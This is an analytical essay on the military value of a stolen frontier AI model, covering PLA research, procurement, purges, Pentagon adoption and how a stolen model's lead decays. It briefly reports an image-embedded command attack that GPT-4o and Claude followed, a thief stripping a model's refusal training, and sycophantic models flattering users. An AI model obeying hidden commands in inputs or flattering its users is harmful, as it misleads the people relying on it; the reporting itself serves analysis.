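A stolen model is more like the stolen atomic bomb design when the thief needs only a fixed level of ability. A cyber unit that wants to enter a particular network, or an office that wants to translate intercepted messages, can use any model good enough for that job, even if the owner has a better one. The thief also benefits sooner than the Soviet Union did, because it doesn't have to enrich uranium or build a factory.

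The comparison with the fighter fits better when two models work against each other. In battle management, the side with the slightly slower or less reliable system might lose most engagements, and success would depend on how well the model worked with the sensors and weapons around it. Even a cyber operation could become such a contest if the network's owner defended it with a newer model than the attacker's.

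A model also loses value faster than either weapon. The Soviet Union took two years to copy the B-29 and then used the copy for years. A stolen model's lead over free ones may last only months, judging by the figures for cyber tasks. For most military uses that require reorganization, the fighter is therefore the better comparison, even though the obstacles that delayed China's fighter have largely disappeared.

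The thief could steal each new model as it appeared, but it might then let its own laboratories decline. Glitz and Meyersson found that East Germany's espionage tended to crowd out the country's own research. If the same happened to the thief and the developer later improved its security, the thief would have an aging model and fewer people able to replace it.

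## How China's military has used the AI models it can already get

China's military can get capable AI models without stealing any. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are open-weight families, so a PLA unit can download one, copy it onto an isolated network and keep it. The unit starts with a finished product, as it would with stolen weights, whereas countries that copied bombers and fighters had to manufacture theirs. If a military's organization limits what a stolen model is worth to it, that should already be limiting what the PLA does with these free ones.

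The public evidence, mainly research papers, patents and purchase notices, shows that the PLA is trying out AI widely and cheaply. There is little evidence of how often ordinary units use the results.

### What Chinese military researchers have published

In July 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The review found that researchers linked to the PLA had trained small Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, had examined more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases.

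The most detailed case comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a model to summarize source code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. The domestic model could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes the code as sensitive, although the method protects secrets only if the code sent to OpenAI was safe to reveal.

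Sunny Cheung, in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reports that researchers in Unit 96941 found no significant difference between the copy's summaries and the original model's in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters calls 96941 an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96. If Cheung is right, interest in language models had spread beyond the cyber specialists who should find them easiest to adopt.

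The project cost little and did not threaten anyone's career, so it is weak evidence of whether the PLA can manage harder changes. Open-weight models have also since removed the problem it solved, because a unit can now load one far better than GPT-3.5 directly onto its closed network, as it could with a stolen model.

Other researchers used distillation to make models small enough for weapons and vehicles. In a 2024 paper, a team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could then analyze live video and support navigation and targeting after losing its radio link. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated maritime operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

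Reuters does not name an American model as the source in either study, and engineers often distill their own large models just to make them smaller. A stolen frontier model could help with distillation by labeling images to train the smaller model. The maritime study does not show how well the system would work against an enemy that used decoys or painted its ships differently.

Some of the research gives commanders reasons for caution. A team at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and according to Cheung, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. A stolen model might have the same weakness.

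Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish such work, so the papers describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024. He treats them as showing the minimum that China can do now. They don't establish a minimum level of military use, because researchers can publish a successful test that no unit ever adopts.

### The American accusations of distillation

The PLA may already have part of what it would gain from stealing an American model, if American officials are right that Chinese companies build their models partly from the outputs of American ones. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described "industrial-scale campaigns," mainly by entities in China, to distill American frontier models.

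*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even one company's share would exceed the 6.4 billion tokens in one of DeepSeek-R1's main training sets by orders of magnitude. But by the paper's own figures, an equal three-way split would make each share 8 to 21 times as large as that set.

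China rejects the accusations, calls the American position AI "hegemonism" and says American companies do similar things. In July, Moonshot denied building Kimi K3 by distillation.

Nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation helped. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which are probably easier to distill than abstract reasoning. That could be a sign of distillation, or Chinese companies may simply have put more effort into skills that customers pay for.

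For the PLA, where the ability came from matters less than the fact that it is now in models its units can download.

### What the PLA has asked to buy

Two US House committees published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models in November 2026. It mostly covers American companies that use the models, but it also covers PLA procurement records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes in detail.

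| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models it named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, which users could adapt locally | GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for developing an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models to write software and build AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| July 2, 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
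| July 10, 2026 | A model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber training range | DeepSeek |

The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and the July 10 notice was for training.

If the limit on a model's value depends on its military use, cyber units should adopt first and command staffs last. These notices came in a different order, with the office network first and the request for command servers six months before the cyber range. But servers for developing a command system are only an early step toward a working one. Cyber units also have the strongest reasons to keep their purchases secret, so public notices probably understate their share.

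The committees found one sign of such private contact. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

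The foreword to House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding from September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could write complete programs for breaking into computers about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. In September, a Chinese cyber unit could therefore download roughly the same ability that it would have had to steal in April.

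Earlier records show similar interest. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA notices over six months seeking tools based on DeepSeek's models. The platform they studied posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. Most of those presumably have nothing to do with software, so the tiny share is not evidence of reluctance. Still, a few dozen contracts could not have reached much of a force the size of China's. Reuters (carried by BusinessWorld) counted a dozen such tenders and could not verify all of those Jamestown had seen.

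CNAS also reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek. Writing persuasive Chinese text is an easy use for a language model, and the unit would not need another service's data to do it.

### The case that the PLA is adopting quickly

The strongest argument for fast adoption comes from Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *China's Military AI Wish List* examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, about 12 a day. The requests ranged from tools that spot intruders on a network to a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

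Many of the requests had small budgets and gave suppliers only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is building prototypes, expects some to fail and wants to find out quickly which ones work. This approach scores well on Horowitz's measure of experimentation.

In a Foreign Affairs article, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), the same researchers argue that the PLA tries whatever AI is available rather than waiting for breakthroughs. It bets that small improvements will add up, so it learns something even from systems that fail. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) likewise treats Chinese military AI as a contest over adoption more than over technology. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* thinks a three-month lead in models can vanish if the other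 side is better at using them.

Such speed would make theft more worthwhile, since a stolen model may stay ahead of the free ones for only a few months. However, the deadlines in the PLA's requests are for suppliers to deliver, and soldiers may start using what they receive much later or not at all.

The PLA also buys from outside the traditional arms industry. Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. They suggest this may be because state-owned firms are slower to adopt new technology. But many PLA requests exclude companies that have operated for less than three years. The rule has exceptions, since the PLA asks for models from DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023.

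Probasco and colleagues caution that the requests do not show whether any supplier produced a workable system or whether the PLA adopted it. The evidence that the PLA experiments quickly is strong, but concluding that it also adopts AI quickly requires assuming that its experiments lead to use.

### Doctrine and the commander's authority

Chinese doctrine gives AI a central place. Chinese leaders describe military modernization in three overlapping phases: mechanization, which brought modern machines; informatization, which connected them through networks; and intelligentization, which adds AI. They expect this to lead to "intelligentized" warfare.

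Under this doctrine, the PLA would try to paralyze an enemy by striking the sensors, networks and command posts that hold its forces together, an approach it calls system destruction warfare. In multi-domain precision warfare, AI would help find those weak points and direct attacks on them from land, sea, air, space and computer networks. This is promising on Horowitz's measure of critical task focus, because Chinese officers can see AI as a better way to do their job, whereas many British admirals saw the aircraft carrier as a distraction from theirs.

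Doctrine is less settled on how much a commander should delegate to AI. Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's official newspaper, published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number stating that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI also grew, from 967 to 2,513, so the share with this message rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent.

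Lim treats the articles as evidence of the institution's commitments, since readers cannot learn officers' private views from an official newspaper. The commitment is compatible with most uses of a model, such as sorting reports or drafting plans. It would matter most in battle management, where much of the gain in speed comes from letting software act before a person reviews each step.

The newspaper also called in June for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that change facts to suit their users' biases, according to Liu (2026) in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

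Chinese military writers disagree about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau found support for it at the National University of Defense Technology and at an institute that designs combat aircraft. PLA researchers like that DeepSeek's models can do advanced reasoning on Chinese chips that lag behind the best foreign ones, which would ease the shortage of computing power.

The skeptics have tested the models and list specific faults. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles. A more compact version fits better but reasons less deeply, and it sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Defense institutes also report uneven response times, results that are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. The skeptics' caution seems to come from these real faults rather than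 a habit of rejecting AI, and an army that fielded the models anyway would be adopting them badly.

### Data sharing and the 2024 reorganization

The PLA's plans depend on combining information from many units, which it has struggled to do. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers. The articles' writers want to use AI to strengthen the steps from finding a target to hitting it, mainly by combining information across domains and moving data better. Many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognize that integration will be a major challenge and could give an enemy new weaknesses to attack.

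China has reorganized its military twice to get specialist units to share resources. At the end of 2015 it created the Strategic Support Force, which put specialists in space, cyber and information operations under a single commander. According to Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), these specialists had worked in separate units that exchanged almost no resources. The new force seems to have had the same problem. In April 2024 China split it into an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, all directly under the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping runs the military.

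The Information Support Force has the job that matters most for a stolen model, because Chinese leaders want it to connect the services' networks and improve joint operations. Defense One (2025) notes that the PLA has long had trouble making its services' systems work together. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission* reports that the PLA is transferring most, but not yet all, of its space-based information support work to the new force and to commercial companies.

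The reorganizations show that Chinese leaders can restructure their military quickly. But a new structure does not make people share, since the second reform had to address a failing that the first was meant to fix. The new arrangement may work better, but two years is a short time to judge it.

*China's AI Arsenal* is more positive about the networks themselves and credits the PLA with significant progress in connecting its sensors and weapons. Officers may still share little data between services even when the networks work. The article also finds that the PLA lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, such as classified images of weapons and recordings of the signals that particular radars give off. It has little combat experience from which to collect more.

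CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese experts raised similar concerns about how the PLA collects, manages and analyzes data and about the quality of its sensors. AI models have improved enormously since then, but the complaints about data have changed much less.

The same gap appears with drones. FlightGlobal describes a report from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research center, which found that all the PLA's services are investing in drones. Caroline and Eli Tirk, who wrote the report, warn against assuming that the PLA is learning to operate drones as fast as Chinese engineers are improving them.

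### Engineers and officers

China has plenty of engineers who can run AI models, and the PLA can hire many of them through contractors. A senior designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA and the defense industry are probably prioritizing models they have trained further for intelligence work. This training requires people who understand both the models and the intelligence.

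This supply of engineers would help a thief less if the thief kept the theft secret. Contractors can install Qwen or DeepSeek openly and reuse the work for another customer, which would be harder with a secret model.

Officers are the weaker part of the workforce. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. These systems might let an inexperienced staff prepare a plan it could not produce on its own. But if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that better predictions make human judgment more valuable, the officers who most need the advice are also the least able to tell when it is bad. According to *China's AI Arsenal*, relying too heavily on such systems could lead the PLA to misread an opponent's signals and make unsound decisions.

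### The purges

In January 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. They are the most prominent targets of a campaign that has removed most of the PLA's high command.

Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, built a database of more than 100 senior officers whom Xi has purged or probably purged since 2022. Taylor Fravel uses this database in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, an essay collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and finds that the purges have affected roughly 52 percent of about 176 leadership posts. Replacing these officers will be slow, because an officer usually serves three to five years at one grade before moving to the next.

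Bonny Lin looks for effects in exercises around Taiwan. In 2024, the PLA started large exercises within three or four days of Taiwanese actions that China objected to. In 2025, the PLA took 19 days to start an exercise in April and 12 days in December, and the April exercise was simpler and poorly prepared. Lin accepts that China may have had political reasons to wait. Two exercises are limited evidence, but they test whether several services can act on one plan, which is the skill that AI-run battle management would need most.

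Another contributor, Joel Wuthnow, thinks the disruption could produce a stronger PLA. He expects the next generals to be better educated and more technically literate than those they replace, and notes that the military came out of the disruptive reforms of 2015–16 stronger.

Horowitz's measure of organizational age can't show whether the purge will help or hurt the PLA's ability to adopt AI. Counted from the last change of regime in 1949, the PLA was 77 years old in 2026, and a purge does not restart the count. But a purge on this scale might remove entrenched groups much as a lost war would, and it might also leave the survivors afraid to take risks.

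The second outcome seems more likely in the short run. Thomas Christensen, another contributor, expects new officers to have a strong incentive to report only good news to Xi. Such officers are unlikely to report that an AI trial failed, and a model whose answers flatter its users would make the problem worse. The China Leadership Monitor adds that the purges show that Xi can remove generals but also that he failed to make the bureaucracy follow earlier orders. A leader who wanted the services to give a stolen model access to their files could meet the same resistance.

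The purges have not stopped small AI purchases, since the notices for software tools, medical work and the cyber range all came out after Zhang's fall. The purges probably hold back battle management more, because someone with authority over all the services has to decide how they share data and who may give orders. Lim wrote in August that the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department was vacant.

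### What papers and tenders can prove

Each kind of public record covers only one stage on the way from an idea to military power.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper or patent | Somebody worked on the method | Whether a unit ever used it |
| Request to suppliers | A unit wanted the product | Whether anyone delivered it |
| Contract award | The PLA chose a supplier | Whether the product worked and people used it |
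| Repeat orders, training manuals | Use has probably become routine | Whether it helps against an enemy |
| Exercise results | Trained staff can use it under pressure | Whether it would work in a real war |

Almost everything known about the PLA and language models belongs in the first three rows. The records understate the PLA's use of these models because they omit classified projects, which are probably the most advanced. They can also overstate it, since many of the published projects may have ended after a demonstration.

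The absence of a known operation is also weak evidence, because China is not at war and victims of a cyberattack often cannot tell which model the attacker used. The evidence supports a cautious ranking of the PLA's organizational capital, but does not provide the number that Horowitz's rule would require. The PLA scores well on experiments and on doctrine that supports using AI, and poorly on data sharing and experienced commanders.

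### Why a stronger model might spread differently

Even if the PLA has been slow to use the free models, it might adopt a much better one faster. Suppose a planning job has 20 steps, any single mistake spoils the plan, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the job correctly only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 98 percent of the time. A sensible staff would reject the 95 percent model, but the same staff might adopt the 99.9 percent one.

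Some of the obstacles in the Chinese evidence are faults of this kind, and a stronger model would remove them. Others would remain.

| Obstacle | Would a stronger stolen model remove it? |
|---|---|
| Unstable or overaggressive tactical advice | Probably, though the PLA would still have to test it |
| Models too large for drones and vehicles | No, since it would be larger still, but it could help train small ones |
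| Missing data on weapons, radars and combat | Very little |
| Units that don't share information | It could write the connecting software but could not order anyone to use it |
| Final decisions reserved for commanders | No |
| Inexperienced senior officers | Partly, through better advice and training |

A stolen model could also spread more slowly than free models. Cheung and Lau write that DeepSeek appeals politically because it is a Chinese achievement that frees the country from reliance on foreign technology. An American model would lack that appeal. Officers would also worry about hidden flaws, and secrecy would keep it from most of the units that now experiment freely.

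The models available to the PLA are improving, which will help to separate these explanations. If the PLA's notices for 2027 move from trial servers to repeat orders and large training contracts, the weakness of the earlier models was probably holding it back. If it keeps commissioning prototypes despite the better models, its organization is the more likely cause, and the same problems would limit its use of a stolen model.

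## Whether the model's owner adopts faster than the thief

The PLA's trouble with sharing data hurts it less if its opponent has the same trouble. Military power is relative, so what a thief gains from a stolen model depends partly on how well the other side uses the original. Adoption capacity theory implies a disadvantage for the United States, because leading militaries are often the most rigid. Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the bureaucratic case for change is hard to make in a military that already sees itself as ahead. The Royal Navy had this problem with the aircraft carrier. If a theft gave two militaries the same model, the challenger might reorganize around it first and overtake the country that invented it.

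In 2018, Horowitz found the American record mixed. Units were trying out new ideas from the bottom up, but spending on AI lagged behind what leaders said about it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since said the department historically deployed too little AI.

### The January 2026 strategy

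Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) He ordered seven projects, each with a single accountable leader and a first demonstration within six months. One project, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting. Hegseth also wanted troops to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

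Several of Hegseth's orders address the organizational demands in Horowitz's theory. The Pentagon's AI office may direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who denies its requests has seven days to justify the refusal. Each service chief has to name someone to develop AI tools and fighting concepts together. Exercises that don't use AI meaningfully risk losing funding. He also distinguished adding AI to existing work from redesigning the work as if AI had existed from the start, which is close to Horowitz's distinction between a technology and an innovation.

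But these are orders, which can achieve little by themselves. Hegseth gave the services 30 days to hand over data catalogs that a Pentagon memo had already required in May 2021. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive only rules that are not set by law. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, points out that program managers have to meet the 30-day target while also following binding provisions in the 2026 defense act. The Cipher Brief adds that the budget did not follow the strategy.

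### Access and routine use

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, with Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and Grok for its 3 million military and civilian workers at the end of August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

The usage figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, conflict. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That same week, a senior official claimed more than 2 million users in a single week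 (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The platform can't have had 2 million users in one week if only 1.7 million people had ever used it, so at least one of the figures is wrong or out of date.

Mazol's figures are the most useful because they separate people who have tried the platform from those who rely on it. He reports that 57 percent of the workforce has tried it and about 17 percent uses it almost daily. Use of generative AI has grown fast from roughly 80,000 people when the second Trump administration began. However, Harper describes the platform as a help with back-office work and similar tasks. Staff had created 100,000 agents on it by April, but building one takes no programming, and the count doesn't show how many are still in use. According to MeriTalk, the Marine Corps' AI lead said in July that how much further adoption spread would depend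 on training, leadership and practical uses.

The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That took longer than Hegseth's 30 days, but approving a new supplier should take more time than updating an existing supplier's model, so the delay doesn't show how soon staff receive a new version of Gemini. Mazol said the department would also spread frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks, which war planners need most.

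The owner's military is short of compute too, even though the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end supply. Mazol said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data center. In September he was asking Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program under which contractors would run government-owned data centers. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said the lack of computing capacity made him scared to see AI going into everything.

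### AI in the war with Iran

The strongest evidence of American use in combat concerns the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. Elbaum counts Maven among the systems that depend on frontier models. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States began Operation Epic Fury against Iran. Stanley said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

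That figure shows heavy use, but not how many of the strikes would have happened without Maven or what they achieved. Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools sift data in seconds so that people can decide which targets to engage, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. By that description, Maven still helps people do an existing job faster, which Horowitz called a sustaining use in 2018.

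Some signs suggest deeper change. Stanley said that operators rebuild their process around the algorithms. He also said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Retiring old systems is a good sign, since organizations often keep the tools a new one was supposed to replace. But none of this changes who commands, which careers lead to high rank or what kinds of forces the United States buys.

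Maven also shows how long adoption can take. It began in 2017, but the deputy defense secretary did not order its transition to a program of record until March 2026. That status gives a system a formal, lasting place in the military's plans and budget. The order took nine years even though pilots and ship captains had little reason to resist this use of AI. The number of users then doubled in about eight months, partly because of a war. An analyst who judged the Pentagon by its peacetime speed would have underestimated how fast it could adopt in wartime, and could underestimate a thief in the same way.

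Stanley said the Pentagon is very good at tactical uses but poor at connecting its supply data all the way back to manufacturers, which it would need to do to prepare for a war of 90 to 180 days. Eight months earlier, Hegseth had given Stanley's office authority over the department's data. But some of the data about early production belongs to private companies, and the rest is in many separate systems, so this authority solves only part of the problem.

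The war may also have helped potential thieves. In Horowitz's terms, Epic Fury could be a demonstration point for AI-assisted targeting, because it showed other militaries a way to use such a system on a large scale. A thief that steals a model after watching the campaign would have less to invent. But it would learn less from the campaign about managing a battle against an opponent that can jam networks and strike data centers.

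### Audits and reorganizations

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February. GAO also found problems with staffing and collaboration in the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, which covers testing systems and monitoring them in use. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the responsible AI office had filled three of its 10 authorized posts.

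It is debatable whether these vacancies slow adoption. The Pentagon's 2022 plan treated testing as a way to speed adoption, because people are quicker to use systems they trust. Hegseth wrote in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment." He may be right about office tools, where mistakes usually do little harm. For targeting and command, Elbaum warns that the military's testing cannot keep pace with new model versions and that an update might fail at something the previous version did well. A few such failures in combat could make commanders stop using the system.

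GAO had also recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department planned to assign job codes by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. A military will have trouble promoting its AI specialists if it doesn't know who they are. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, and the agencies agreed. Without a record of its failures, a military may repeat them.

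The Pentagon office in charge of this work keeps changing. Its predecessor closed in 2022. In August 2025, the Pentagon moved the current office under the undersecretary for research, so its chief no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. In the fall of 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence." In November, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website listed only two officials. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's director had left the job and that several other senior posts were empty, and the Pentagon would not say who was running Maven.

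The new name probably matters little, and China's purge of its high command is a far larger disruption. But a program central to American targeting should have a head whom other officials can identify, and Hegseth had asked for one in January. On this evidence, the American military is further along than the theory's picture of a complacent leader suggests. It has broad access to frontier models, growing routine use and a tool it has used heavily in war, but the evidence that it has changed how it fights is thin.

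### When the owner and its military disagree

A frontier model belongs to a company, and the American military is only one of that company's customers. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, and it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Talks later broke down because Anthropic would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued. Hegseth's strategy calls for every AI contract to allow "any lawful use."

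A thief would in some respects have more control over a stolen model than the armed forces of the country that developed it, because the thief would have no contract to negotiate. It could use a stolen Anthropic model for purposes that the company had refused to allow the Pentagon, once its engineers had undone the model's training to decline such requests. It could also run the model wherever it had enough chips. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access only through the cloud, so the military can't build the models into weapons or field equipment.

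The Pentagon's advantages over a thief are support, new versions and several suppliers. In September, Harper listed Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, so a dispute with one company does not leave the military without a good model. But the military would have to rebuild whatever depended on that company's product, a delay that a thief would not face.

### How far ahead are American models?

How long a stolen American model stays valuable to China depends on how soon China could build or download an equally good one. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about three to nine months. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model, and the research group Epoch AI put it closer to seven, according to The Cipher Brief. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June that it was six to nine months (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with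 U.S. safety debate*). The comparison of cyber skills by Britain's AI Security Institute implies about five months, and the newsletter *AI* put the lead at nine after the new American rule on chips.

Stanford University's AI Index suggests that the American lead over China has almost disappeared. Elbaum cites its figure for the Arena leaderboard, where the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, down from 17 percent in 2023. But a gap in scores doesn't translate directly into a lead in months, because two models can score alike on short questions even though one is much better at a task that takes all day.

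Most of these figures compare released models, but a thief would prefer an unreleased one. If a developer tests a model for three months before release and the public lead is seven months, a thief who takes it at the start of testing gains about ten months. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China may have strong unreleased models of its own, in which case it would gain less from the theft.

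### How a stolen copy ages

A stolen model does not improve unless the thief can develop it further, while the thief's rivals and its own companies keep improving their models. The theft saves the thief the time it would need to match the stolen model unaided, minus the time it needs to field the model. If matching it would take nine months, a use that takes two months to field saves the thief seven months, and a use that takes eighteen months saves no time.

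| Months until the thief would catch up unaided | Gain if fielding takes 2 months | Gain if it takes 6 months | Gain if it takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 months | None | None |
| 9 | 7 months | 3 months | None |
| 24 | 22 months | 18 months | 6 months |

The first two rows roughly span current estimates, and the last would require an unreleased model far ahead of anything public. A cyber unit might field a model in two months, while battle management could easily take eighteen or more. Because some uses take only months, The Cipher Brief overstates the case when it calls the current American lead effectively meaningless in military terms on the grounds that armed forces need years to absorb AI.

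The models that the owner's military uses also age. Elbaum notes that developers release new frontier models every four to six months, so a nine-month-old copy is probably one or two versions behind. But American troops have the newest version only if the Pentagon installs it quickly. If a new model comes out every c months and the Pentagon takes d months to deploy each one, the version in use is between d and c + d months old. With a six-month cycle and Hegseth's 30-day target, it is one to seven months old. If deployment takes eight months, it is eight to fourteen months old. A thief's cyber unit that fielded a just-finished model in two months would then be using a newer model than the Americans.

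Elbaum proposes giving the military exclusive access to important models before their public release, mainly because Chinese companies can distill a model soon after it comes out. The proposal could backfire by making models more valuable to steal, since others would have to wait longer to copy them legally. The owner benefits from the delay only if its military uses the time well.

For slow uses, the race depends much more on reorganization than on theft. Suppose the American military gets a model as soon as the developer finishes it, and a thief copies it two months later. Both immediately start building battle management around it. If the Americans need 24 months and the thief needs 18, the thief is ready in month 20, four months before the Americans. If both need 18 months, the Americans are ready two months before the thief. In either case, a thief who could have caught up on its own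 within nine months of the theft would have had an equally good model by month 11. A more flexible challenger could therefore overtake a rigid leader in battle management without stealing anything.

This calculation assumes that the thief starts reorganizing only when it gets the model. It could start much earlier with free models, as the PLA may be doing in its experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen. If the thief has already done twelve of the eighteen months' work, only six remain, and the theft gains it three months instead of none. The thief would need to design its software so that engineers can swap one model for another. Hegseth ordered American program managers to build systems that way too, and this design would help both sides equally.

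A thief could also use the stolen copy to improve its own models, for instance by training them on the copy's outputs. Suppose this brings each later Chinese model forward by three months. The PLA would still need eighteen months to adopt AI for battle management, and the stolen copy would be obsolete by then. But the PLA would have a Chinese model three months more advanced than it otherwise would, so even the slowest use would benefit. How long that benefit lasts depends on compute and on know-how that the weights don't contain. Meanwhile, the owner can use its newer models to speed up its research, so the American lead could still grow after the theft, though more slowly than without it.
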